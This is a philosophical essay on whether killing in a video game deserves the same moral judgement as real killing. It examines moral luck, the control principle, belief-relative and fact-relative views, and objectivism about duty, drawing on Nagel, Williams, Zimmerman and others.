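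Hartman does not claim that Kant accepted moral luck. Philosophers distinguish the *scope* of responsibility, meaning what a person is responsible for, from its *degree*, meaning how much blame the person deserves. On Kant's view, the servant is responsible for more than a servant whose identical lie does no harm, but Kant wrote too little to establish whether he also considered the first servant more blameworthy. *Kant's Philosophy of Moral Luck* (2021) also rejects the standard picture of Kant as an opponent of moral luck. Kant's authority therefore gives little support to the control principle, though the principle may still be true.

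Everyday cases support it better. If a woman steps on your toes and you learn that someone pushed her, you stop blaming her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) describes two equally careful drivers, one of whom kills a dog that runs into the road. We may expect them to feel differently afterwards, but we are reluctant to blame one more than the other. Step 3 relies on a corollary of the principle, that we should not morally assess two people differently if the only other differences between them are due to factors beyond their control.

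However, most of us blame murderers more than people who try to kill and fail. Defenders of the control principle often answer that we rarely know how serious an attempt was, and that success is evidence of commitment. If we knew that two gunmen were equally determined, we would supposedly blame them equally. This answer works less well for a person who mistakes a game for reality. He completes the act and sees his victim fall, so we have much the same evidence of his resolve as of a murderer's. Anyone who still blames him less needs another explanation. The distinction between scope and degree offers one, since the murderer is responsible for a death and the player is not, even if both deserve the same amount of blame. Philosophers who accept moral luck draw the opposite conclusion and reject the first step of the argument from control.

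The second step is more modest, because it requires only that the truth *can* lie outside the agent's control. Cecchinato stipulates that it lies entirely outside the agent's control in his case of deception. But if a pupil could have asked a technician and discovered that his battles were real, his ignorance is partly his own doing, and the corollary no longer covers him. Whether he deserves blame for that ignorance is a separate question. The argument is therefore strongest for perfect deceptions and weakens as the truth gets easier to find.

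### Actual and justified belief

Albert believes without evidence that video game characters are sentient. A definition limited to *justified* beliefs excludes him, yet Cecchinato blames him. Albert also enjoys killing the characters and hopes that they are real people.

His hope and enjoyment might explain the blame without his belief. He resembles the player who uses virtual murders to feed his fantasies of killing, and that player knows his victims are unreal. To isolate the belief, we can imagine a different Albert who takes no pleasure in killing and would much prefer the characters to feel nothing, but who kills them anyway to finish the level. He is willing to take what he regards as a person's life for a score. He too seems blameworthy, which suggests that an unjustified belief can matter by itself.

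It does not follow that actual belief is all that counts. The essay in The Philosophers' Magazine mentions someone who notices that a baby's candy is marked as poisonous to infants but fails to infer that the baby is in danger. In a similar case for games, a drone pilot's console carries a notice that the pictures are live, but he persuades himself that he is watching training footage because that is more comfortable to believe. If only actual belief counted, he would be as innocent as Ender.

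A defender of the belief-relative view could avoid both mistakes by applying the lenient standard only when the agent believes that nobody will get hurt and has good reason to believe it. Ender meets both conditions, Albert fails the first, and the pilot fails the second. An unjustified belief could then incriminate someone but never excuse them. This asymmetry seems reasonable, because we can expect anyone who asks us to judge a killing as a game to have looked at the evidence first.

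The amendment applies the standard for real acts to Albert without implying that he is as bad as a murderer. The control argument treats two agents as equal only when they have the same intention and the same justification, and Albert has no justification. How much blame he deserves remains open. If his belief is a delusion he cannot help, the control principle counts against blaming him for holding it, though perhaps not for choosing to kill while he holds it.

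### Luck in evidence

The control principle is also a problem for the justified-belief version, because a person's evidence depends partly on luck. Suppose two pupils at Ender's school have been told that their battles are simulations, and both are ambitious enough to keep fighting even if they learned the battles were real. A technician pushes a letter under each door with proof that they are real. One pupil reads her letter and fights the next battle anyway. The other pupil's letter slides under the carpet, so she fights the next battle still believing it is a simulation.

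The first pupil now justifiably believes that she is killing people, and the second justifiably believes that she is not. On the belief-relative view, the standard for real acts applies to the first and the standard for fictional acts applies to the second. But neither pupil had any control over where her letter went, and they are otherwise alike. By the corollary they should be equally blameworthy, so the principle that was supposed to support the view contradicts it here.

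One response is to accept that the two are equally to blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Zimmerman thinks that people can be blameworthy because they would freely have done wrong in other circumstances, even if they are responsible for no actual wrong. The second pupil would then deserve as much blame as the first because she too would have ignored the letter. But by the same reasoning, a man who has killed only characters in games, and who would kill people for fun if he had the chance, would be as blameworthy as a murderer. His beliefs about his targets would matter only as evidence of what he would do. Nagel went further and applied the principle to people's characters and to the causes of their choices, neither of which they fully control. He concluded that the area of genuine agency shrinks "to an extensionless point", leaving nobody to blame for anything.

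Most defenders of the principle prefer to restrict it, excluding *resultant* luck (luck in how an act turns out) but accepting *circumstantial* luck (luck in the situations people face). Where a letter lands is circumstantial luck. Demirtas (2025), in *Drawing a Line*, calls rejecting only resultant luck the most popular position in the debate, but notes that its stability is unclear. Some critics of this position argue that either all kinds of luck must matter for responsibility or none can.

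David Enoch has suggested a comparison that could justify the restriction. In his example, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a basketball coach must choose who takes the final shot in the last seconds of a tied game. We assess her choice by the probabilities available to her, not by whether the ball goes in. In Enoch's phrase, we ask how well she played the hand she was dealt. If blame works the same way, we should judge a pupil's choice by her evidence, and treat whether her targets are real as we treat whether the ball goes in. The first pupil has different evidence, because the letter is in front of her, and she acts terribly given that evidence.

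This comparison favours justified belief over actual belief, whereas the control principle does not. A coach who chose her shooter by horoscope would have chosen badly however sincerely she believed in it. The comparison also requires us to count only evidence available *to the agent*, and to ignore evidence lying unread under a carpet. But it proves only that we can assess choices without regard to their outcomes. It does not prove that blame is such an assessment, since a murderer may act with perfect rationality. Enoch also cares about such assessments because how well someone chose predicts their future behaviour better than the outcome does. That gives some reason to set outcomes aside, but the reason concerns the usefulness of a practice, not control.

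### When the agent is not sure

People may also be unsure whether their targets are real. The simplest way to extend the belief-relative view is to weigh the expected harm against the benefit of playing. Let *p* be the probability, on the player's evidence, that the targets are real, *H* the harm if they are, and *B* the benefit of playing. Playing is then acceptable in expectation only when

*p* × *H* < *B*, or equivalently *p* < *B*/*H*.

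Suppose, using invented figures, that a death counts as a harm of 1,000,000 units and an evening's enjoyment as a benefit of 10. The limit is then 10/1,000,000, or 1 in 100,000.

| How sure the player is that nobody is real | *p* | Expected harm | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 100,000 | No |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | No |
| 99.999% | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | No (exactly at the limit) |
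| 99.9995% | 1 in 200,000 | 5 | Yes |

Being 99.9 percent sure is not nearly enough, because the expected harm is still a hundred times the benefit. Yet we would normally say that someone who is this sure, on good evidence, justifiably believes he is playing a game. Under Cecchinato's definition, the lenient standard would then apply to him, even though he should stop according to the calculation. Either a belief needs stronger evidence to count as justified when lives are at stake, or the view should replace belief with probability. This makes little difference to ordinary players, because the probability that a game bought in a shop secretly kills people is presumably far below any such limit.

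By the same calculation, a player sometimes ought to investigate before playing. In the last row of the table, playing at once has an expected value of 10 − 5 = 5. If the player could find out for certain whether the game was harmless by giving up 1 unit of value, then checking first, and playing only if it was harmless, would have an expected value of almost 9. So he ought to check, even though playing without checking would be better than not playing at all.

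Non-consequentialists may reject this kind of weighing because it treats the player's fun and the victim's life as amounts of the same thing. Suppose the game has a million spectators, who each get 10 units of enjoyment. *B* is then more than 10,000,000, which exceeds *H*, so the formula permits playing even when the player is *certain* that a real person will die. Many people would object that no amount of entertainment can justify killing somebody who has not agreed to the risk. They might prefer a rule of caution like the one Guerrero (2007) defends in *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, whose title gives the gist of the rule. Such a rule would apply however entertaining the game is.

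But a cautious rule forbids far too much if we read it as forbidding any risk of death. Someone who drives to the cinema takes a small chance of killing a pedestrian, and few of us think she should stay at home. A non-consequentialist therefore also needs some probability below which a risk is acceptable. She can deny that we find this threshold by dividing the benefit by the harm, and she might base it instead on what people could reasonably accept from one another.

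### Context and audience

All these versions of the view appeal only to the agent's state of mind. Robert Hanna, in *Pretending and Wrongdoing* (2025), argues that this is not enough to determine the morality of pretending. He asks whether it is wrong to pretend to do something wrong, and considers "shooting an air gun", by analogy with playing air guitar. In his view, this pretence can be wrong even when the context makes clear that nobody intends to shoot, because someone might do it to encourage real shootings or to mock the victims of one.

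Both of these pretenders have bad aims, so a theory about states of mind can condemn them. A harder case for such a theory is a white person who puts on blackface and tap-dances in the street, intending to criticise blackface. Hanna thinks that a play or film made with the same intention could be morally acceptable if its framework made the criticism plain to any reasonable audience. The street performance has no such framework, and he finds it objectionable despite the dancer's intention. He concludes that in many cases, perhaps all, the morality of a pretence depends partly on how an audience receives it.

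This objection is strong against the view that good intentions are enough, but belief-relative discontinuity concerns justified beliefs about results, and an audience's reaction is a result. The dancer has every reason to expect that passers-by will feel insulted, even if he means to be ironic. Hanna himself writes that pretenders must be highly sensitive to their context and audience, which is a demand on what they notice and believe.

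To tell the two explanations apart, we need a performer whose beliefs about the audience are well-founded but false. Suppose a director convinces an actor that the cameras are running and that the passers-by on a real street are extras who have read the script, then sends him out to perform the same routine. The passers-by would be just as offended, but most of us would blame the director and not the actor. Hanna allows that people can unintentionally do wrong by pretending, so he could still call the performance wrong. That would be a judgement of the act, while the control principle concerns only how much blame the actor deserves for it.

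## The fact-relative view, moral luck and what one ought to do

An actor who has no way of knowing that the passers-by are real may deserve no blame for insulting them, but he has still insulted them. The fact-relative view gives such facts a larger role. Cecchinato defines *fact-relative discontinuity* as the claim that different outcomes make it appropriate to judge isomorphic fictional and real acts differently, whether or not the agent justifiably believes that his act is fictional. A player who has every reason to think he is hurting people, but has been tricked and hurts nobody, would then deserve less blame than someone who does the same to real victims.

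This contradicts the control principle, so anyone who holds the view has to reject the principle and accept moral luck. Cecchinato notes that some philosophers reject the principle, citing Brynmor Browne as an example, but does not argue that we should.

### Two kinds of luck

Bernard Williams introduced the phrase "moral luck" in 1976 and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, expected it to sound like an oxymoron. In his reply to Williams, Nagel gave the usual definition, which is that moral luck occurs when a significant aspect of what someone does depends on factors beyond his control, yet we still judge him morally for that aspect.

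To illustrate luck in *results*, Nagel describes a driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and the driver cannot stop, he will blame himself for the child's death. If no child appears, he has only a small lapse to regret, though his negligence is the same. To illustrate luck in *circumstances*, Nagel describes a concentration camp officer who might have led a harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power. A man who led a harmless life in Argentina might have become such an officer if he had not left Germany on business in 1930.

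One could object that a bad result only makes us *feel* that the driver is worse. Nagel answers with the example of someone who has left a baby in the bath with the water running. As he runs upstairs, he already knows that he has done something awful if the baby has drowned, and has merely been careless if it has not. He can state both verdicts before he knows which one applies, so the shock of the outcome did not produce them. A player who has ignored a warning that his targets may be real could reason in the same way while he waits to find out. This shows that the verdicts are stable, but they could still be mistaken.

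Williams's main example was a fictional version of the painter Gauguin, who leaves his family to pursue his art. Williams argues that only success as a painter could justify the decision. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he uses the case to argue that either moral value is sometimes a matter of luck or it is not the supreme kind of value. He later took the second option, on which morality excludes luck but matters less than we thought. He also had a theory of why people want morality to exclude luck. In a passage on the Information Philosopher site, he describes the Kantian picture as a consolation for the unfairness of the world, because it makes moral worth depend on a capacity that all rational beings share equally.

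Nagel objected that if success determines only how Gauguin feels about his choice, the example does not show that morality is subject to luck. The same objection applies to games. Someone could agree with the later Williams that a deceived player's life has gone better because nobody died, and still hold that the player is morally on a par with a murderer. The fact-relative view requires the stronger claim that luck changes the moral verdict.

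### The case for luck in results

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher of law Michael Moore argues from the fact that we resent people more when they succeed in doing harm, feel guiltier when we ourselves cause harm, and care about consequences when deciding how to act. He thinks the best explanation is that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy. His opponents explain these reactions differently, for example by treating success as evidence of commitment.

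Moore also questions whether a successful killer is lucky at all. Suppose two gunmen fire in the same way and a freak gust of wind deflects one bullet. In ordinary speech, only the gunman who misses has had unusual luck. The other controlled his shot in the normal sense, even though he did not control the wind. Likewise, it would be strange for a murderer to complain that he was unlucky not to be in a secret simulation. This is a good reason not to excuse the murderer, but it leaves open whether we should be more lenient with the deceived player, who is the one with the freakish luck.

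In *Accepting Moral Luck*, Hartman avoids relying on the intuition that the driver who kills is worse, because other people have the opposite intuition and that conflict is the problem of moral luck. In a book on moral luck, he argued by analogy about three people who have each resolved to commit murder. Sneezy sneezes and never pulls the trigger. Off-Target fires, but a bird intercepts the bullet. Bulls-Eye fires and kills. Hartman claims that if luck in circumstances affects blame, then Sneezy is less blameworthy than Off-Target, even though she would have fired if she hadn't sneezed. Off-Target resembles Bulls-Eye in much the same way that Sneezy resembles Off-Target, so we have some reason to think that Off-Target is less blameworthy than Bulls-Eye.

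The argument targets philosophers who accept luck in circumstances but not luck in results. They can reply that a sneeze is the wrong kind of circumstance. It is plausible that a man who never faced the Nazi regime is less guilty than a collaborator, but much less plausible that a determined assassin is less guilty because she sneezed. If we replace Sneezy with the man in Argentina, the first comparison becomes more convincing, but it no longer resembles the second. Moore argues for the same conclusion more briefly, saying that "luck is luck" and must be irrelevant everywhere if irrelevant anywhere. Hartman himself thinks this merely restates what Moore needs to prove.

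The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes an argument on the other side to Matthew Talbert. When two assassins shoot the same victim, theories of causation disagree about whether each assassin contributes more to the death when either bullet alone would have killed the victim or when it took both. Talbert finds it implausible that we need to settle this dispute before we can know how much to blame the assassins. But if the size of someone's contribution to a death doesn't affect blame, it is hard to see why the death itself should. The argument also applies to the Voodoo Video Game. It is debatable whether the players or the scientist's machinery kill the people on her planet, but we do not seem to need an answer before we condemn a player who knows about the planet and keeps playing.

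Browne, in "A Solution to the Problem of Moral Luck" (1992), accepts moral luck but changes what blame involves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he suggests that if the control principle is false, we should respond to wrongdoers with a kind of anger that is not directed *against* them, rather than with hostility or a wish to punish them. We can feel more of this anger towards a successful murderer than towards an unsuccessful one. This gives Cecchinato a difference in appropriate responses, but it is less clear that the difference is one of blameworthiness, because anger without hostility may no longer be what most people mean by blame.

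### More to blame for, or more to blame

Michael Zimmerman uses the distinction between the scope and the degree of responsibility to explain what the fact-relative view gets right while keeping the control principle. On his account, a murderer is responsible for more than a deceived player is, but is no more blameworthy.

Many of our reactions could depend on scope. A victim's family can demand that the murderer apologize or explain why he did it. The deceived player has no victim, so no family can demand this of him. It makes sense to treat the two very differently in these respects, even if an observer who knew everything about their choices would condemn them equally. The fact-relative view would then be right about what each has done but wrong about how bad each of them is.

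This requires Zimmerman to deny that blame adds up. If the attempt carries some blame and the death carries some more, the murderer's total is higher. Zimmerman has to say that the attempt and the death both come from one choice, and that this choice fixes the total however many things it leads to. Tiffany sets out an opposing premise, that the blame someone deserves for a wrongful act depends partly on how responsible he is and partly on how wrong the act is. Another of Tiffany's premises is that one person's act can be a worse offence than another's even when only luck prevented the second person from causing the harm he intended. Together, these premises allow two people to be equally responsible and still deserve different amounts of blame. Whether the murderer deserves more blame then depends on whether the death makes the killing a worse *act*, which is a question about right and wrong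 rather than about luck.

### Guilty of what one would have done

If it is unfair to blame people for bad luck in results, it seems equally unfair to blame them for bad luck in circumstances. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined two corrupt judges who would each take a bribe, but by chance only one is offered one. Similarly, suppose a trickster tosses a coin to decide which of two video game players he will convince that the characters on the screen are real people. The first player believes him and keeps shooting. The second is told nothing and plays as usual, but he too would have kept shooting if convinced, so the two differ only because of the coin toss.

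On the belief-relative view, the first player is as bad as a murderer and the second is innocent. Zimmerman, who blames people for what they would freely have done, has to call the two players equally guilty. In his example, George shoots and kills his target, and Georg would have done the same if a truck had not blocked his view.

Nathan Hanna (2012), who is not the Hanna who wrote about pretending, explains in *Moral Luck Defended* why opponents of moral luck need to appeal to what people would have done. The control principle and its corollary imply that George and Georg are equally blameworthy, but not that both are as blameworthy as murderers. We could equally conclude that George deserves no more blame than we would normally give a man who has killed nobody. Every wrongdoer has some possible counterpart whom circumstances kept from acting, so this reasoning would eventually clear everyone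 of blame for what they do. Facts about what people would have done block this result because they give us a reason to raise Georg's blame to George's level instead of lowering George's.

Hanna then gives two examples in which such facts do not seem to make a person guilty. Jimmy has promised his wife that he will stop eating at the local McDonald's. He knows that he would give in if he drove past while it was open, so he takes another route. It would be absurd to blame him as if he had broken his promise. Counting only circumstances that a person cannot avoid does not help. If the restaurant closed, Jimmy could no longer choose whether to drive past it while it was open, and he would then count as being as guilty as a promise-breaker. Jenny has grown up in an isolated utopia and has never developed the traits that would help her resist tyranny. She would have collaborated under the Nazis,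 but few of us would call her as guilty as an actual collaborator.

Hanna suggests that Georg seems guilty because he was trying to kill someone and failed through luck. Jenny has no such plans. By this test, the trickster's second player is more like Jenny than like Georg. He may be callous, but that evening he wants to play a game and does so.

Hartman reaches a similar conclusion by considering what blame is for. When we blame people, we protest against an attitude they have expressed and invite them to feel remorse. He imagines that God or an angel has told Jan that her husband Charles would gamble away their savings if he lost his job. Charles still has the job, thinks such gambling is wrong and has never been reckless. If Jan blamed him now, he would be bewildered. She would have nothing in his actual conduct to protest against, which suggests that he is not blameworthy. The example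 supports this conclusion but doesn't prove it, because Hartman concedes that blame can be inappropriate for other reasons even when somebody deserves it.

Zimmerman's view also seems to imply far too much guilt, because all of us would presumably do terrible things in some circumstances. Peels, in *A Modal Solution to the Problem of Moral Luck*, favours the distinction between degree and scope but treats the threat of absurdity as the main objection to it. His solution, as the title suggests, concerns which alternative possibilities count. Restricting these possibilities could clear Jenny of guilt, because her world is so unlike Nazi Germany. It would not obviously clear the second player, who would have been in the first player's situation if a coin had landed differently.

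One can also reject an earlier step in the argument. Hanna argues that the control principle does not entail its corollary about comparing two people, and he rejects the corollary. Without the corollary, one can excuse people for what they could not help and still blame the murderer more than the deceived player.

### Does the choice depend on moral luck?

Cecchinato claims that the choice between his two views depends on whether moral luck is possible, but this now looks too simple in at least three ways.

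First, people who accept moral luck do not normally blame the innocent. In Nagel's view, a driver who is entirely without fault and kills a child has nothing to reproach himself for, although he will feel terrible (Williams called the feeling "agent-regret"). Nagel suggests that in cases of negligence and attempt, blame looks like the product of a person's fault and the seriousness of the outcome. We cannot take this literally. If the outcome counts as zero when nobody gets hurt, then a would-be murderer who misses deserves no blame at all, which Nagel does not believe. If *f* is the fault and *s* the seriousness of the outcome, a better formula is

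blame = *f* × (1 + *s*).

Let the fault be 1 for someone who means to kill and 0 for someone who justifiably thinks he is playing an innocent game, and let a death count as 1. The ordinary killer then scores 1 × (1 + 1) = 2, and the deceived player scores 1 × (1 + 0) = 1. Ender and the ordinary player both score 0, because no outcome can multiply a fault of zero. With the letters used earlier for the blame that each deserves, the argument from control led to D = K > P = E, and this formula gives

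K > D > P = E.

Michael Otsuka defends a principle with the same structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he thinks that we are blameworthy only when we had enough control to avoid all blame, but that the harm we do can then make us more blameworthy. On this kind of view, outcomes matter when the agent believes the act is real, but not when he justifiably believes it is fictional. On fact-relative discontinuity, they matter whatever he believes. Defending that view in full would require blaming Ender more than the pupil on the real simulator. This means accepting blame without any fault, which moral luck as Nagel and Otsuka understand it does not include.

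The second problem is that denying all moral luck does not lead to the belief-relative view. What someone believes depends partly on his circumstances, as the coin toss shows. A philosopher who excludes every kind of luck will judge the two players by their characters or by what they would have done, or will agree with the sceptics that nobody is to blame for anything. None of these verdicts depends on what a player happens to believe this evening. The belief-relative view is therefore right only if moral verdicts can depend on luck in circumstances but not on luck in results.

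*What Makes Circumstantial Luck Different and Why it Matters* offers a reason to think that this combination is coherent. When luck affects results, we judge the thing that is lucky, but when it affects circumstances, we judge something else. We might say that the trickster's coin gave the first player an opportunity and that we judge what he did with it. If he then turns out to have killed someone, and we blame him more for that, we are judging the lucky event itself.

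The third problem is that the line between the two kinds of luck is hard to draw in a game. Suppose a technician replaces a live video feed with a simulation the day before a player sits down. The absence of victims is then already part of the player's circumstances. If the technician instead cuts the connection just after the player presses the button, their absence looks like luck in results. It would be odd to blame the player less in one case than in the other, since he makes the same choice with the same evidence. Philosophers who accept only luck in circumstances should probably treat both cases as luck in results, and count as circumstances only what affects the player's evidence or his options as he sees them. That would save the belief-relative view, but we would have drawn the line by first deciding that evidence is what matters.

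### What one ought to do

The debate about moral luck mostly concerns blame, but the double standard is also supposed to cover which acts are permissible. One can deny that outcomes affect blame while holding that they determine what a person ought to do.

This second claim is known as *objectivism*. G. E. Moore, in *Ethics* (1912), held that an act is right only if no alternative would have had better actual results. He accepted that someone might therefore do wrong through bad luck without deserving blame. Thomson, who devised the corrupt judges example, defended objectivism in "Imposing Risks" (1986) by considering how people give moral advice. If a friend asks you what he ought to do, you try to find out the facts rather than study his beliefs. Peter Graham's "In Defense of Objectivism about Moral Obligation" (2010) shows that one can be an objectivist without thinking that only consequences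 matter. On his view there may be constraints against harming people, but whether an act violates them depends on the facts.

An objectivist who rejects luck in blame can say that Ender acted wrongly but is not to blame, and many people will find this natural. The deceived player is a harder case for the objectivist. He killed nobody, so he did not violate any duty not to kill, yet he seems as blameworthy as a murderer. The objectivist must either accept that people can deserve blame for acts that were not wrong, or say that trying to kill someone is wrong in itself. The second option makes wrongness depend partly on the agent's beliefs, because nobody can try to kill a person whom he takes to be a cartoon.

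Tiffany's premise that the amount of blame depends partly on how wrong an act is makes it harder to keep the two topics apart. If the outcome determines how wrong the act is, then luck in results affects blame too. An objectivist about duty who wants to exclude luck from blame must deny Tiffany's premise or measure wrongness differently when assigning blame.

H. A. Prichard argued against objectivism in a 1932 lecture, "Duty and Ignorance of Fact". He pointed out that on this view a driver coming out of a side road has a duty to slow down only if there is in fact traffic on the main road. If the road is empty, a man who races across it without looking has neglected no duty. We could also hardly ever know our duties, since we rarely know all the results of our actions. Prichard concluded that a person's obligations depend on what he thinks about his situation.

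The most damaging counterexample to objectivism comes from Frank Jackson's "Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Nearest and Dearest Objection" (1991). A doctor, Jill, is treating John for a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial. Drug A will relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but she cannot tell which is which. Jill clearly ought to prescribe A, although she knows it is not the best drug for him. Jackson concludes that what she ought to do depends on expected results, calculated from her own probabilities. Zimmerman, formerly an objectivist, found the case decisive, and in *Living with Uncertainty* (2008) he argues that our obligations depend on the evidence available to us.

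### Two consoles

An adaptation of Jackson's case, with invented figures, shows how the problem arises for games. A player sits in front of two consoles that look and behave exactly alike. One runs an ordinary game, and the other controls weapons aimed at real people. He knows this, but not which is which. An evening on the harmless console would be worth 10 units, an evening on the other would be worth −1,000, and watching a film instead would be worth 9.

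| | If the left console is linked | If the right console is linked | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play left | −1,000 | 10 | −495 |
| Play right | 10 | −1,000 | −495 |
| Stop | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Playing either console has an expected value of ½ × 10 + ½ × (−1,000) = −495. (Playing would beat stopping only if the chance of picking the linked console were below 1 in 1,010.) But whichever console is linked, playing the other one is 1 unit better than stopping. According to an objectivist who ranks acts by these values, the player ought to play the harmless console and would be wrong to stop. He can work this out, so he knows that stopping is wrong, yet any decent person in his position would stop.

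Unlike Ender, the player has only true beliefs, but he doesn't know which console is which. The act supported by the facts can therefore differ from the act supported by the evidence even when nobody has made a mistake. If we apply the fact-relative view to permissibility, we hold the player to a standard that he has no means of following.

Graham has an answer to cases of this kind. A conscientious person does not only try to avoid doing wrong. She cares about how serious the wrongs are, and will accept a small one to avoid risking a grave one. If we measure an act's wrongness by how far it falls short of the best option, stopping falls short by 1 unit for certain. Choosing a console falls short by 0 or by 1,010 with equal probability, or 505 on average. So the conscientious player stops, as everyone agrees he should. (With this measure, the agreement is guaranteed. The best option is always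 worth 10, so the average shortfall is 10 minus the expected value, and whatever minimizes one maximizes the other.)

Zimmerman finds this unsatisfactory because he thinks a conscientious person would never deliberately do what she is sure is wrong, as Graham's conscientious player does. The objectivist can reply that the wrong is trivial, and that someone who refused to risk it, when refusing might lead to a massacre, would care too much about avoiding wrongdoing himself. But then "wrong" no longer guides choice, which is one of its main uses. A person who asks what he ought to do usually wants to know which option to choose, and the player has to get that answer from the theory of conscientiousness. The essay in The Philosophers' Magazine considers reserving "wrong" for the fact-relative sense and finding other terms of criticism for everything else, but expresses doubt that ordinary language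 has a suitable set.

Thomson's point about advice favours the objectivist. Suppose the player asks a technician, "Which console ought I to play, if either?" If she knows that the right-hand one is linked, she will say "the left", not "neither". She seems to be correcting him, as though it had been true all along that he ought to play on the left. Thomson's opponents can reply that the technician has given him new evidence, which changed what he ought to do. That reply is coherent, but it implies that the true answer to his question before she spoke was that he ought to stop, which makes it puzzling what he was asking.

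The objectivist has more difficulty with a player who asks nobody, sits down on the left and happens to get the harmless console. By objectivist standards he did what he ought to have done, and the player next to him who got up and left did not. The objectivist can add that the first player deserves severe blame for risking people's lives and that the second deserves none. Prichard, Jackson and Zimmerman would say, more simply, that the first player acted wrongly when he sat down.

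## How bad the outcome is, whatever the agent believed

It is a good thing that the player who sat down at the left-hand console without asking got the harmless one. If he had got the other, people would have died, and that would have been worse even if he had deserved the same blame. Cecchinato bases his second claim on judgements like this. He grants, for the sake of argument, that a deceived player who thinks his victims are real is as blameworthy as someone with real victims. The outcome is still less bad in the deceived player's case, because nobody was harmed. So one moral difference between fiction and reality remains however the dispute about moral luck turns out, and it depends on the facts. He calls it an *axiological* discontinuity, meaning that it concerns how good or bad things are, not how anyone should act or feel.

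### The "Better Than" Test

Cecchinato proposes the "Better Than" Test to detect this difference. We compare a fictional event with its isomorphic real counterpart and ask whether it would be better for the evil to happen in fiction than in life. A clear preference for fiction is evidence of discontinuity, whereas if any preference would be arbitrary, that is evidence of continuity.

Ordinary games easily pass the test, since we would all rather someone ran over a pedestrian in *Grand Theft Auto* than in the street. The deceived player's game also passes, and his beliefs and intentions cannot explain our preference because they match those of a real criminal. The Voodoo Video Game, in which every character's death kills somebody on a distant planet, fails because a person dies either way.

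Cecchinato points out that some policy arguments already assume it is better for an evil to occur in fiction than in reality. Neil Levy and Dannielle Cisneros have suggested that virtual child pornography might protect real children by giving potential abusers a substitute. Cecchinato notes that it might equally reinforce their desires. But he thinks that if research proved that playing *Rape Day* reliably prevented real rapes, it would be hard to deny that it is better for the evil to occur in the game.

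The test alone can't support that argument, because it compares one fictional act with one real act, and a fictional act that was only slightly less bad would still pass. Someone who would accept a thousand simulated assaults to prevent a single real one must think each simulated assault is less than a thousandth as bad.

### Different norms or fewer victims

According to Cecchinato, a preference for fiction shows that there are double standards for fiction and reality. But we have similar preferences between real events. If a gunman fires into a crowd, everyone would prefer that the bullet hit a wall rather than a person, yet nobody concludes that shots that hit walls have their own moral norms. As with the outcome-based argument, a single principle about harm is enough to explain both this preference and our preference for virtual murder over murder.

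The Voodoo Video Game supports this simpler explanation. Its characters are as fictional as those of any other game, but the test classes it with real killing. The shot that hits the wall is real, but we prefer it to a shot that kills, just as we prefer an ordinary game to a murder. Our preference evidently depends on whether anyone gets hurt, which usually matches the distinction between fiction and reality because ordinary fiction hurts hardly anyone. Cecchinato therefore goes too far when he says that fictional states of affairs are *never* as bad as their real counterparts. His own example is an exception, so the claim should be limited to ordinary fiction.

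A tie is also weak evidence of continuity. A fantasy and a crime can both be wrong for different reasons. Two events could likewise be equally bad for different reasons, and the test would then wrongly suggest continuity.

The test also does not refute a strict moralist about attitudes. Someone who takes the verse about adultery in the heart literally can hold that the lustful look is as great a sin as the deed, and still agree that the deed does more harm to the betrayed spouse. The test does establish that a harmful event is worse than an otherwise identical harmless one, but very few people have denied this.

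### Why both views can accept the claim

The belief-relative view is about how to judge what agents do, so its defenders can agree that a real massacre is worse than a simulated one. In fact, they need to agree, because they judge the deceived player severely for what he believed he was doing, and his belief that he was killing people counts against him only because actually killing people would be terrible. A belief that he was snapping twigs would not count against him.

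The badness of outcomes also matters to people other than the agent. Suppose a technician sees a man who is eager to kill sit down at the console that controls real weapons. She can secretly switch him to a simulation. On the belief-relative view, he will be equally blameworthy either way, but she obviously ought to switch him, because it will save lives.

To reject the claim, someone would have to think that only the agent's state of mind matters. Someone who thinks that only states of mind matter would still have to count the victims' pain, because pain is a state of mind.

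Hurka (2010), in *Right Act, Virtuous Motive*, describes a moral theory that explains how the two kinds of judgement fit together. It starts from things that are good or bad in themselves, such as pleasure and pain. In its consequentialist version, an act is right because of the good it *causes*, while a motive is virtuous because of the good it is *directed at*. Right acts and virtuous motives usually go together because both depend on the same goods and evils, but a false belief can separate them. In one of Hurka's examples, a prosecutor who wants to protect society convicts an innocent man on good evidence of his guilt. The prosecutor's motive is virtuous, but his act is wrong given its actual effects. Ender is in much the same position, whereas the deceived player is in the opposite one because he aims at deaths and causes none.

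### Pleasure in imaginary evil

The comparison so far has covered only harm to victims, but a fictional event may contain something bad even if it harms nobody. G. E. Moore argues for this in *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). He asks what we would think of a thing if nothing else existed. He thinks a universe containing only minds absorbed in cruelty, with no hope of ever thinking of anything else, would be worse than no universe at all.

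Moore argues that when these minds enjoy contemplating pain, the situation gets worse as their enjoyment increases, even if the amount of pain stays the same. This is his reply to the possible objection that we dislike only the pain. He adds that cruelty is just as odious when the pain is imaginary.

Moore also counts felt pain as a great evil in itself, and says that when it accompanies an evil state of mind it adds only its own evil. Let *c* be the badness of a sadist's enjoyment and *p* the badness of what his victim suffers. The real crime then has a badness of *c* + *p* and the deceived sadist's game has a badness of *c*. The difference is *p*, as it would be if his enjoyment did not matter. Counting the enjoyment makes the game and the crime worse by the same amount, so the gap between fiction and reality narrows only as a proportion. If *p* is 100 and *c* is 40, the game is 40/140,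 or about 29 percent, as bad as the crime, whereas without *c* it would not be bad at all.

Hedonists disagree with Moore about the sadist. Guy Fletcher discusses a form of hedonism on which every pleasure is good in itself, and he argues that our intuitions about malicious pleasures might mislead us. If this hedonism is right, *c* is negative and the deceived sadist's evening was to that extent good, but the difference between the game and the crime is still *p*.

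### Whether belief affects badness

Moore's claim about imaginary suffering is more convincing when someone wrongly believes the suffering is real than when he knows it is made up. In *The Ethics of Singing Along*, an essay on listeners who sing along to violent rap lyrics, Smuts imagines someone who hears about a disfiguring car crash and takes malicious pleasure in it. The pleasure is no less bad if the report was false, and the deceived sadist is in a similar position.

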